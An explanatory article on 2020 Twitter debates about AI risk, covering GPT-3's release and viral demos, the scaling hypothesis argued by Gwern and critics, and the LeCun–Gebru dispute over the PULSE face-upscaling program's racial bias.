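# AI risk on Twitter in 2020: GPT-3, belief in scaling, and Timnit Gebru's exit from Google

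## GPT-3 and the Twitter demos of July 2020

Much of the public argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2020 took place on Twitter (now X). Four developments contributed to it: the release of the language model GPT-3, the spread of a belief that larger neural networks would lead to general intelligence, a June dispute over a biased image model, and the researcher Timnit Gebru's exit from Google in December. The longer arguments usually appeared elsewhere, in papers, essays, forum threads and company emails, which people on Twitter shared and debated.

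By then, machine-learning researchers used Twitter for work, linking to new papers and discussing them in the replies. *TweeNLP* (2021) presents a search portal for "NLP Twitter", the circle of researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text), where they could catch up on a week's discussion in one place. Earlier, *Tweeting AI* (2017), an analysis of posts about AI, had found that experts tweeted largely about technical work and conference news, while general users worried more about automation.

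Other groups met them on Twitter. AI ethics researchers studied bias, lack of accountability and other harms of systems already in use or being built. The rationalists, a community around the forum LessWrong and the blog Slate Star Codex, had long feared what a future AI might do. Startup founders and investors were looking for products.

These people meant different things by "AI risk". Ethics researchers meant harm that AI systems already do to people, while rationalists meant future danger from AI at least as capable as humans. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, described hostility between the two camps months before GPT-3 appeared. The near-term side called the long-term worry overblown and a distraction from real problems, and some on the long-term side answered that their problems mattered far more than any present concern.

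### How GPT-3 worked

GPT-3, built by the San Francisco company OpenAI, is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and can then generate text of its own. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. That was about 117 times as many as its 2019 predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion.

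OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. For each passage, the network assigned a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusted the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. OpenAI did not train the model separately in translation, arithmetic or programming.

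GPT-3's novelty was that a user could set it a task by writing a prompt, the text for the model to continue. Until then, the usual method was fine-tuning, which required a dataset of thousands of labelled examples and a further round of training for every new task. If the prompt is "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Kenya:", the most likely continuation is "Nairobi", because the text has twice followed a country with its capital and will probably do so again. The model's parameters don't change in the process. The two pairs only show which task the user wants, and the fact about Kenya comes from training. If the pairs were "France: Europe. Japan: Asia." instead, the same model should continue with "Africa".

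Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which typically left room for 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general-knowledge questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned models that also had to answer without looking anything up. The model still struggled on some tests of reading comprehension, and on one that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another. The paper left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. OpenAI also trained smaller versions, from 125 million parameters upwards, and on many tasks the larger models benefited more from examples.

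### From the paper to the July wave

OpenAI put the GPT-3 paper online on 28 May 2020, and it drew little attention outside a few blogs. In an early headline on 1 June, ZDNet wrote that the model hinted "at the limits of language models for AI". Dale (2020) collected this headline in *GPT-3*, along with the more excited headlines that followed.

On 11 June OpenAI (2020) announced an API that let outside developers send text to the model on the company's servers and get its output back. Access was by invitation, in what The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described as a free two-month private beta. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 for most of 2019 for fear of misuse, so it had to explain why it was now selling something much larger. It said an API is safer than a published model because the company can cut off a customer who does harm, though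 it also wanted the revenue.

More invitations went out in the following weeks, and the demos began to spread in mid-July. Tweets by Sharif Shameem, the co-founder of a small startup called Debuild, did the most to start the trend. On 13 July Shameem posted a video of a "layout generator". The user typed a description of part of a web page, and the program returned both the code and the finished item. A week later, MIT Technology Review quoted two of the descriptions in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. One was "a button that looks like a watermelon", and the other was a request for large red text above a blue Subscribe button.

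Shameem's demo worked like the Kenya example. He wrote two samples, each a description followed by matching code in JSX, a notation that web developers use to lay out pages. The program added the user's description after the samples and sent the whole text to GPT-3, which continued it with more JSX. Ordinary software then displayed the result. In a tweet preserved by the AI news site AIhub, Shameem said that two samples had been enough, apart from a few failures such as tables whose code ran past the output limit.

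Shameem also had the program imitate Google's homepage from a prompt that began "the google logo, a search box, and 2 lightgrey buttons". In its report on the demo, Business Insider wrote that Shameem had trained GPT-3 on code from sites such as GitHub. This seems inconsistent with Shameem's own account and with an 18 July tweet by the engineer Shreya Shankar, who explained that API users could not fine-tune the models. On 17 July Shameem posted a working app in React, a toolkit for interactive web pages, also generated from a description.

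More demos followed within days. On 18 July, Jordan Singer, who tweeted as jsngr (2020), showed a plug-in for the design program Figma. The newsletter *I build my ideas #8* (2020) explains that Singer gave GPT-3 two examples, each pairing a description of an app with a structured list of the items on its screen. GPT-3 then wrote such a list for a new description, and the plug-in turned the list into a drawing, fetching photographs and icons from online collections. Singer opened the thread with "This changes everything" and conceded further down that the plug-in's own logic handled more of the task than Singer liked to admit.

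The investor Delian Asparouhov gave GPT-3 the first half of an investment memo and got back several fairly coherent paragraphs, including a section on risk. Francis Jervis used the model to turn plain English into legal language. In an example recorded in Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos*, a mouldy apartment became a dwelling "infested with toxic and allergenic mold spores". The newsletter also shows why developers were excited. Its writer's hobby project, which invented podcast episodes, used to require half an hour of fine-tuning GPT-2 for each show. With GPT-3, pasting in about 30 real episodes was enough.

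OpenAI's Twitter account gained 16,000 followers between the publication of the GPT-3 paper in May and the days after the weekend of 18 July, according to The Business of Business. About 5,000 of them came in the last five days of that period, after the first demos went viral.

### Why the demos misled

People who post demos on Twitter choose which outputs to show and seldom say how many they discarded. Many of the July demos also hid the prompt. Delip Rao, a machine-learning researcher, examined the sources of that month's excitement in Page Street Labs' *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*. Most of the early videos Rao saw seemed to come from alumni of Y Combinator, the startup programme that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had previously run, though Rao had no data to confirm this. Investors with large followings amplified the videos. People whom OpenAI had let past the "velvet rope" posted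 screenshots partly to show that they had access. Rao thought the videos were more impressive than the model was in real use, and suggested treating them as an upper bound on what it could do.

The demos were hard to check because few people had access to GPT-3. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, posted an essay by GPT-3 replying to philosophers who had written about it and, unusually, explained how it was made. Millière had used the game AI Dungeon, which ran on the model, had replaced some sentences with later attempts, and had published only the two most interesting responses. Millière said a serious assessment would need the API, many trials per task and no cherry-picking. Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World*, which reported this, added that Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and well-known critic of such systems, had repeatedly asked for access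 without getting it. *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (OpenAI, 2020) reported that the company had received "tens of thousands of applications" by 22 September.

Max Woolf, a data scientist who had written popular tools for GPT-2, had access to GPT-3 and used it to write humorous tweets. Woolf judged 30 to 40% of them usable, compared with 5 to 10% from GPT-2. The programmer Simon Willison (2020) quoted the estimate on 18 July, along with Woolf's conclusion that a failure rate of 60 to 70% was "patently unsuitable for a production application".

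GPT-3 was a large improvement over GPT-2, but a poster could easily hide its failures. Suppose that someone generates five tweets with GPT-3 and posts the best, and that each has a 35% chance of being usable, the middle of Woolf's range. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. With GPT-2, at 7.5%, it would be about 32%. A reader who sees only the posted tweet can't tell whether the model succeeds a third of the time or nearly always.

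Woolf's figure is one person's judgement of one kind of joke, and the rate varied widely by task. In *This is the OpenAI API. It makes spookily good twitter bots*, Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, prompted GPT-3 with 15 tweets from an account that rates dogs and found about 19 in 20 of its imitations reasonable. For fiction, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen estimated that one sample in five was worth showing, compared with about one in a hundred for GPT-2.

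People also posted failures, and Gwern objected to the conclusions they drew, writing that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A model may give a wrong answer because the prompt was unclear, the examples were too few or the settings were poor, and another prompt may get the right one. Gwern had evidence from a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The GPT-3 paper had reported a score no better than chance, and better prompts raised it above 70%.

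This point about what the network contains is sound, and it counts against anyone who declared a skill missing after one or two attempts. But it makes inability very hard to establish, since there is always another prompt to try. It also does not answer Woolf's complaint, because someone building a product needs to know how often the model will be right for a customer who has not spent a week learning to write prompts. A correct answer also does not always show the skill it seems to show. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, suspected that GPT-3 used many of its parameters to memorise bits of the internet.

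### Pesenti's complaint and OpenAI's answer

The most prominent attack came from Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook. On 18 July, Pesenti entered "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust" into an app that used GPT-3 to write a tweet about any given word. Pesenti posted the offensive results and called the model "surprising and creative" but "unsafe due to harmful biases". Pesenti thought more progress was necessary before anyone put such models into products.

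Pesenti's screenshots were also selected, so they don't show how often the app produced such things. Frequency matters less here than it does for demos of useful skills, which are misleading if the model can't repeat them reliably, because a company can be in serious trouble if its product insults one customer in a thousand. Abubakar Abid, then a doctoral student at Stanford, made a stronger claim about frequency on 6 August, saying it was hard to get GPT-3 to write anything about Muslims that did not involve violence.

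OpenAI's own paper had reported that the model described women more often by their appearance and that its text about Black people was consistently low in positive sentiment, as Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020) pointed out. The larger versions seemed somewhat less biased than the smaller ones. Altman replied to Pesenti that OpenAI shared the concern, which was a large part of why it had begun with a beta and reviewed apps for safety before they could go live. He also mentioned a new toxicity filter, on by default. When VentureBeat asked what the filters might accomplish, a spokesperson declined to elaborate.

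The linguist Emily Bender, who later wrote a critique of large language models with Gebru, told VentureBeat that GPT-3 was "not different in kind" from GPT-2 in its approach or its risks. Bender thought the underlying problem was training on more text than people can check by hand.

On Sunday 19 July Altman tweeted, "The GPT-3 hype is way too much." He called the model impressive but said it had "serious weaknesses" and made "very silly mistakes", and he described it as "just a very early glimpse" of how AI would change the world.

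### Which risks people raised

No one seems to have counted the July threads by topic, and the threads are hard to recover because they survive mainly as tweets embedded in articles by journalists and bloggers. An embedded tweet normally loads from Twitter's servers, so it can disappear from a page years later. An archived note from Birdwatch (2023), Twitter's scheme for fact-checks by users, now appears with a notice that embedding is "no longer reliably available". Sometimes a copy outlasts the original. *OpenAI’s GPT-3*, a repost of the MIT Technology Review article, still includes a tweet in which the AI researcher Kate Devlin responded to the model's sexism and racism with "I am rehearsing my shocked face". The surviving tweets are therefore the ones editors found striking at the time, usually without the replies.

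Bias is the most prominent risk in that record, at least among researchers. AIhub's collection includes six tweets from July and August 2020 about offensive or biased output, and one in which the linguist Rachael Tatman begged people not to use language models for medical advice. The collection has none about lost jobs, misinformation or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual tasks.

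People whose work the demos imitated worried about their jobs. Asparouhov responded to the finished memo in capitals and expletives, saying that "we" were done for. A web developer who had seen Shameem's React app wrote in *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends* that it was "both amazing and freaking me out", and got a reply from a colleague who had already outlasted several such tools. Shameem expected GPT-3 to increase the number of programmers.

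Concern about misinformation shows up less in the surviving tweets than in the press and in OpenAI's rules, which barred spam and astroturfing (fake grassroots campaigns). The concern had some basis, since the GPT-3 paper had found that people struggled to tell the model's news articles from human-written ones. Axios also raised the risk of phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords.

People often discussed AGI, but more to ask whether GPT-3 was a step towards it than to warn of its dangers. Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy* noted that parts of the technology community both hoped and feared that it was. A sceptic in Marginal Revolution's *The case against the import of GPT-3* (2020) called the model a "dead-end on the way to AGI", arguing that it was a three-year-old design with a few numbers made much bigger, and found it less impressive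 "without the tweet selection bias". Gwern also saw GPT-3 as an old design made bigger, but drew the opposite conclusion in a long essay on scaling, which rationalists discussed on their forums.

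## The scaling hypothesis and who came to believe it

Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* began as an item in a newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and Gwern has kept editing it. The current page includes a passage dated 26 October 2020, a footnote from that December and an editor's note from October 2025, so some of it was written after the arguments in which it is often cited.

The scaling hypothesis is that simple neural networks become generally intelligent given enough size, data and computing power. The idea is older than GPT-3. Gwern met its advocates in 2004 and thought they were practising numerology, but conceded in 2020 that "I was wrong and they were right".

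### Gwern's argument

The argument starts from the way a model's error, which researchers measure as loss, falls as the model grows. To calculate loss, they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token in a test text, then average the results. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Earlier in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Researchers call the formula for such a curve a scaling law.

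Gwern argues that lower loss matters because a model has to learn more to reach it. A network that predicts text letter by letter soon learns that "e" is more common than "z", then which words exist, then that "Washington" often appears near "Jefferson". These early lessons reduce the loss a lot, while later ones are harder to learn and reduce it very little. Any reader would notice if a model picked "he" or "she" at random for a character called Janelle, but getting every such pronoun right would reduce the model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the information in one coin toss).

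Gwern estimated that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and that models were still more than 0.4 bits worse. The gap came from everything the models got wrong, such as whether ice cream melts in a freezer, whether a character is still alive, or what a dozen schemers at a dinner party will do next. A model would have to get these things right to predict text as well as a person does, and Gwern didn't see how it could without understanding them.

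GPT-3 was the evidence that language models kept improving as they grew. Gwern had expected the gains to fade by about 100 billion parameters, but they had not faded at 175 billion. The model had also become much better at picking up tasks from a prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Gwern concluded that scaling to trillions of parameters would be "both possible and useful", at a cost of perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Gwern also concluded that AGI might come from simple networks at a scale no one could yet afford.

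Gwern also had doubts. The claim that perfect prediction requires understanding "never struck me as convincing", because many methods solve AI in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe to do it in practice. Learning to reason from text might take more text than exists. The networks might use up their capacity on facts and never learn logic, or might need a different design to handle abstraction. GPT-3 persuaded Gwern because it seemed to have worked anyway. But as far as Gwern knew, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which size, and Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what the next fall in loss would bring. The scaling law predicts loss, but no comparable law predicted abilities from loss.

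### Working the formula

Gwern used the version of the scaling law in the GPT-3 paper:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is the computing used in training, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With 1,000 times as much computing, the loss is about 1.24, or 28% lower.

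Because the exponent is so small, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by only about 10%, and halving the loss takes nearly 1.9 million times as much. Gwern guessed that people's error is about half of GPT-3's, and calculated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computing to match them. If the computing used in the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would reach that level in 2027. Gwern called this extrapolation irresponsible, with reason. Kaplan and colleagues had expected the trend to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, less than three times what GPT-3 used.

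The essay also seems to mix units. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The 3.3 comes from GPT-2's perplexity of about 10, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.32, so this figure is in bits. But the 1.73 is the formula's output, which appears to be in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In nats, GPT-2's loss was only 2.30, so the fall to 1.73 is about 25%. Even this comparison is rough, since OpenAI may not have measured the two models on the same text.

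The correction means that GPT-3 reduced loss by less than Gwern thought, but it doesn't weaken the forecast. Gwern had asked what another 30% fall in loss would bring if a 50% fall had brought so much. If a 25% fall was enough to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, then 1,000 times more computing would bring another step of about the same size.

### OpenAI's rivals, Twitter and the experts

Gwern thought OpenAI was the only laboratory acting on the hypothesis. Gwern considered Google Brain too practical to spend heavily on something so speculative, and believed that DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, expected to spend another decade or two building AGI piece by piece, inventing an algorithm for each function of the brain. OpenAI had less money than either and was betting, like a startup, on an idea that others dismissed. As evidence, Gwern noted on 26 October that no comparable model since GPT-3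 had exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG. But that was only five months after the GPT-3 paper, and a laboratory could have been training something larger without announcing it.

To illustrate the general attitude, Gwern told readers to look at machine-learning Twitter and "see the disdain for the scaling hypothesis". Gwern wrote this at least three months after the GPT-3 paper. It is the impression of one partisan of scaling, who did not quote or count any tweets. A footnote imagines a researcher who has to choose between budgeting tens of millions for computing and tweeting that scaling is a dead end, and who chooses the tweet.

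Gwern's harshest charge was that experts' public reassurances about AI risk were "meaningless", since the experts would make them whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. Reassurances that would be made either way are no evidence of safety, but Gwern's case that the experts would have said the same thing regardless is weak. Gwern pointed out that eminent people had confidently predicted failure for deep learning in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and that few had since admitted their mistake. That is a record of bad forecasts, and people can make bad forecasts sincerely. If the reassurances do carry no information, they are not a sign of danger either.

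### The case against

The most detailed criticism came from within the rationalist community. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who worked in machine learning and ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2, wrote two Tumblr posts in late May and then combined them on LessWrong as "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". nostalgebraist argued that researchers already knew larger models did better, and that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". On one standard set of language tests, adding one worked example to the prompt raised the model's score, but adding more barely helped. For arithmetic, OpenAI had given the model 50 solved sums before each question, and nostalgebraist questioned what the fiftieth would teach anyone who could already add.

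In the comments, nostalgebraist went through the paper's graphs task by task. The average score rose slowly with model size. On many tests, including most of the reading comprehension tests, the curve was nearly flat by 175 billion parameters. On others, the scores varied so erratically that there might have been no trend. This was a serious objection to Gwern's argument, because loss had fallen smoothly over the same range.

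A commenter called dxu replied that a flat curve may come just before a jump. Arithmetic scores had barely changed in models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and had then risen fast, and dxu saw similar jumps in several other tests. When nostalgebraist looked at the graphs again, most of these jumps seemed to be noise. The two could not settle the question because there was only one model at each size. A more damaging reply was that one of the flat curves was for the word-meaning test Gwern had cited, where Matt Brockman's prompts had since closed half the gap to fine-tuned models. At least some of the flatness was therefore due to how OpenAI had asked the questions.

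Other readers accepted that GPT-3 had only confirmed a prediction, but thought the confirmation was itself news. One commenter had half expected scaling to have a hidden catch. After the paper, this commenter's confidence that language models would scale rose from 60% to 90%, and their estimate of the chance that some kind of transformative AI was less than five years away rose from about 20% to 30%.

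Reviewing the post later, nostalgebraist stood by most of it but withdrew a line calling the paper about the least interesting of its kind imaginable, and admitted being "blindsided" when OpenAI offered prompting as a product. By then nostalgebraist, writing as nost (2021) in *larger language models may disappoint you*, had accepted that loss would keep falling, perhaps as far as it could go, and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of human abilities. The remaining question was whether any affordable increase in size would make a model noticeably smarter. On most tests GPT-3 had only matched BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had achieved very little. On this view, future models would be "highly impactful, but banal", and still weak at abstract reasoning.

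On 27 October 2020 Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Facebook that trying to reach intelligence by enlarging language models was "like building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". The airplanes might break altitude records, he wrote, but reaching the moon would need a completely different approach. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) quoted the post. LeCun relied on tests by Nabla, a medical technology firm that two of his former colleagues had helped to found. Nabla had found GPT-3 helpful for simple office tasks but unreliable for medical questions. Robitzki reported in *The “Godfather of AI” Just Trashed GPT-3* that the model failed to add up a medical bill and advised a mock patient to commit suicide.

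Nabla's results were a good reason to keep GPT-3 out of hospitals, and OpenAI's guidelines already warned against using it there. But we can't tell from those results what a model 100 times larger would do. LeCun's comparison depends on there being a limit to what scaling can achieve, and Gwern doubted there was one.

### How many people believed it

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked on Twitter that GPT-3's progress suggested "the answer to life, the universe and everything is just 4.398 trillion parameters". In Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* the answer is 42, and 2⁴² is about 4.398 trillion. That is 25 times as many parameters as GPT-3 has. Gwern opened a section of the essay with the joke, but it is weak evidence that Hinton expected AGI at that size.

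In July 2020 Andy Jones argued on LessWrong that the world might be in an "overhang", meaning that companies could already afford a far more powerful system but had not realised it. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million in computing, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings. They could afford a billion-dollar model, and Jones expected projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 on "timelines measured in months".

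Nine months later no one had announced such a project, and Jones called the post "pretty 'shrill'". GPT-3 had led Jones to drop everything and move into AI safety, but Jones didn't know of anyone else who had done the same, even in circles that should have been primed for it. Jones now thought it had been a mistake to treat such a strong reaction as typical.

In August 2020, LessWrong users posted their AI timelines as probability distributions over the date of human-level AI. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* combined the 14 forecasts, giving more weight to those with more reader votes. The median was June 2047, and the single most likely date was November 2033. These dates are far apart because many forecasters divided their probability between two scenarios. Ethan Perez, for example, gave a 25% chance to AGI from existing methods, probably around 2029, and spread the other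 75% over the rest of the century and beyond, in case AGI needed new breakthroughs. Several people gave some probability to AGI from scaling GPT-3, but few were confident in it. The question was also loose enough for participants to use different definitions of AGI.

On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of a first, weak form of AGI rose from a low of about 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021. Forecasts should have moved closer if belief in scaling had kept spreading after GPT-3, so the rise suggests that some of the excitement of summer 2020 wore off. The Metaculus question is not directly comparable with the LessWrong forecasts, because it required only that a single system pass four particular tests, which is well short of doing all human work.

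The best evidence of what researchers believed is from two years later. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed them in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), asking whether scaling up existing techniques, with the resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Only 17% of those who took a side agreed. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree, the largest error about colleagues' opinions in the survey.

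The survey statement is stronger than a belief that scaling is useful, and it doesn't mention AGI. On a separate question, 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI. Even so, over 72% thought the field focused too much on scale. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the researchers the survey was aimed at, and 58% of the respondents were in the United States.

None of this measures opinion on Twitter in 2020. The metasurvey comes closest, because 37% of respondents had heard about it there and only 21% said they did not use Twitter for research. Michael and colleagues suggested that popular discussion of scaling might not reflect what the field thought. A few enthusiasts who post a lot could cause that mismatch, though the survey cannot show that they did. In 2020, Gwern had seen mostly disdain for scaling in the field. In May 2022, Gwern observed that opponents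 of scaling now thought of themselves as a powerless minority. Gwern said believers were in fact still the minority, which the survey supports.

### The record since

Gwern made this observation in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a review written two years after GPT-3 and annotated later. By the time of the review, DeepMind and Google Brain had both made scaling a priority, and several organisations had built models on the scale of GPT-3. The 2020 essay had described a race between companies as unlikely. The October 2025 note on the essay's question of whether GPT-3 would start one reads "Roughly, yes".

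In the 2022 review, Gwern expected video generation to be the next problem that larger models would solve, and thought automated mathematics might soon improve suddenly. Gwern also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and would hide them inside products such as search. In a later annotation, Gwern called this "the most important wrong prediction". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success panicked the other companies into rushing out their own chatbots. The mistake was about how companies would behave, so it doesn't count against the scaling hypothesis.

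By late 2026 the best language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This is very hard to reconcile with the 2021 forecast that larger models would stay weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". Gwern was right that the approach could still improve a lot.

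It is less clear whether scale alone was enough, because developers also changed how they trained and used the models. Gwern's review credits "striking gains" to further fine-tuning and to having a model write out its intermediate steps. After DeepMind found that developers had been training their models on too little data for their size, Gwern also predicted that parameter counts would stop rising for a while. Because scale and methods have both changed since 2020, the strongest form of the hypothesis, that simple networks only need to be larger, has not been tested on its own.

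LeCun has not changed his mind. On 23 October 2023 he tweeted that language models had "very limited reasoning and planning abilities", and that making them bigger and training them on more data would not fix this (LeCun, 2023). The proofs are strong evidence against his claim about reasoning, although he could answer that producing them took more than size and data. In January 2026 MIT Technology Review reported on his new company, AMI Labs, under the headline *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models*. The company's approach is to train a system on video to learn an abstract representation of what is happening, and then to predict what comes next in that representation, ignoring details that no one could predict. In an interview in the journal *Daedalus*, Manyika and LeCun (2026) discussed using predictive models of this general kind to design chemical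 compounds, treat patients and control robots.

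## The June dispute between Yann LeCun and Timnit Gebru over PULSE

The dispute began in June 2020, after a program called PULSE turned a blurry photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp picture of a white man. LeCun blamed the training data, and Timnit Gebru objected. After a week of argument, LeCun left Twitter on 28 June. He criticised GPT-3 on Facebook that October.

LeCun had won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and had founded Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had co-founded the group Black in AI. Her best-known study, Gender Shades, written with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, found that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. According to VentureBeat, this work played a major role in decisions by Amazon, IBM and Microsoft to halt or end sales of facial recognition to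 police.

### How PULSE chose a face

A team at Duke University developed PULSE (Menon, Damian and colleagues, *PULSE*, 2020), a program that can enlarge a picture of a face 64 times in each direction, from 16 × 16 pixels to 1,024 × 1,024. It produces about a million pixels from 256, so it has to invent most of the detail in the result.

Earlier programs usually learned to minimise the squared difference between their guess and the original photograph. The paper shows that the best guess by this measure is an average of all the faces that fit the low-resolution image, which is why the results looked smeared. PULSE instead searches among the faces that an existing generator, Nvidia's StyleGAN, can make. StyleGAN turns random numbers into realistic pictures of people who do not exist. Nvidia's researchers had trained it on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr.

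PULSE starts with a random set of numbers, has StyleGAN generate a face from them, and shrinks that face to the size of the blurry input. It measures how far the two small pictures differ, adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference, and tries again. After 100 steps, or about five seconds, it should have a face that satisfies

‖shrink(G(z)) − input‖ ≤ ε

where z is the set of numbers, G(z) is the face StyleGAN makes from them, and ε is a small tolerance. Many different faces meet this condition, and nothing in it favours the person in the photograph. The face that comes back therefore depends on which faces StyleGAN tends to make and on how PULSE searches among them.

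After the Obama picture spread, the Duke team added a section on bias to the paper. It quoted an earlier analysis by Joni Salminen and colleagues, who had classed 72.6% of the faces StyleGAN generated as white, 13.8% as Asian, 10.1% as Black and 3.4% as Indian. These percentages describe what StyleGAN produces on its own, not what PULSE returns. The photographs used to train StyleGAN were also mostly of white people. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) had people label 1,000 of them and counted 69% white and 4% Black.

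Menon and colleagues also tested whether their search was at fault. Changing the region it covered or starting from many random points seemed to have no effect. PULSE found a match for 79.2% of photographs of Black people, 83.4% of those of white people and 90.2% of those of Latino or Hispanic people, and the team thought these gaps were too small to be the main cause of the bias. But the test used only 100 photographs per group, and it counted any match as a success, even if the face was of a different race. They concluded that the bias came mostly from StyleGAN.

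They also published a model card, a summary of a model's uses and limits in a standard format that Gebru had helped devise. In it, they described the face version of PULSE as an art project and warned against using it to identify anyone. They acknowledged that the usual test set for such programs, made up of celebrities, was almost 90% white, so researchers could easily miss this kind of bias.

### The exchange

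On 19 June the Twitter user Bomze posted Face Depixelizer, a free demo of PULSE. designboom named the demo's creator as the Russian developer Denis Malimonov. The next day the user Chicken3gg posted the Obama result. The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020) reported that other people got white-looking faces from pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State, tweeted that the Obama image "speaks volumes about the dangers of bias in AI".

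LeCun answered Wyble on 21 June: "ML systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because the network had learned from mostly white faces, and that training exactly the same system on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African.

Gebru replied that she was "sick of this framing" and that "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." She told LeCun to watch a tutorial that she and a colleague had just given at a major computer-vision conference. Huge protests against racism had followed the police killing of George Floyd in May, and Gebru wrote that even now people would not listen to Black researchers: "If not now during worldwide protests not sure when." She pointed out that the sociologist Ruha Benjamin had spoken that year at ICLR, a conference LeCun was president of.

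The same day, LeCun wrote that avoiding bias was more a job for engineers than for researchers, because bias did more damage in a product than in a paper. This annoyed people who had not objected to his first tweet. Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, told The Verge that she could not understand how the head of an industry lab could overlook the way research sets norms for products. LeCun denied ever suggesting that research had no such effect.

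On 22 June LeCun answered Gebru in a thread of 17 tweets. He wrote that he had not said systems are biased *only* when data is biased, and he listed other causes. He ended by asking people to discuss such questions "in a non-emotional and rational manner" and not to assume bad intent. Gebru withdrew, writing that his colleagues might or might not try to educate him, but that she had "better things to do than this". LeCun said he was sad that she would not discuss the substance.

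Other people kept arguing. On Thursday 25 June, LeCun endorsed an anonymous critic of social-justice activism on Facebook. Later that day he tweeted that he admired Gebru's work, wished they could fight bias together and was sorry that "the way I communicated here became the story". Some copies of the tweets are dated 26 June, probably because of time zones. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* quotes her reply that it had become the story "because its a pattern of marginalization". Jerome Pesenti, who attacked GPT-3's biases three weeks later, apologised for how the conversation had escalated.

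On Sunday 28 June LeCun asked everyone to stop attacking each other, and in particular to stop attacking Gebru, and signed off with "Farewell everyone". He later returned to Twitter, though it is unclear when. Marcus's *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* reproduces remarks that LeCun posted, apparently on Twitter, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. LeCun was certainly tweeting about language models by October 2023.

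### Whether the data was to blame

LeCun's thread named five causes of what he called societal bias: the data, the features, the model architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. Features are the properties of an input that a program uses, such as the distance between the eyes. He argued that engineers used to design features by hand and built in their own biases, whereas modern networks learn them from raw data. "This leaves us with data as the primary source of bias," he wrote. He thought the most efficient remedy was to show the network each category of example equally often during training.

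Yoav Goldberg, who works on language processing, agreed that biased data produces biased systems but replied that some systems are biased whatever the data, that a completely unbiased dataset is practically impossible, and that systems can amplify a small bias. The theorist Maxim Raginsky said LeCun's claim needed proof, because researchers otherwise treat learning as an interaction of data, architecture, training method and loss function. Alex Rubinsteyn pointed out that equalising the categories is itself an algorithmic choice.

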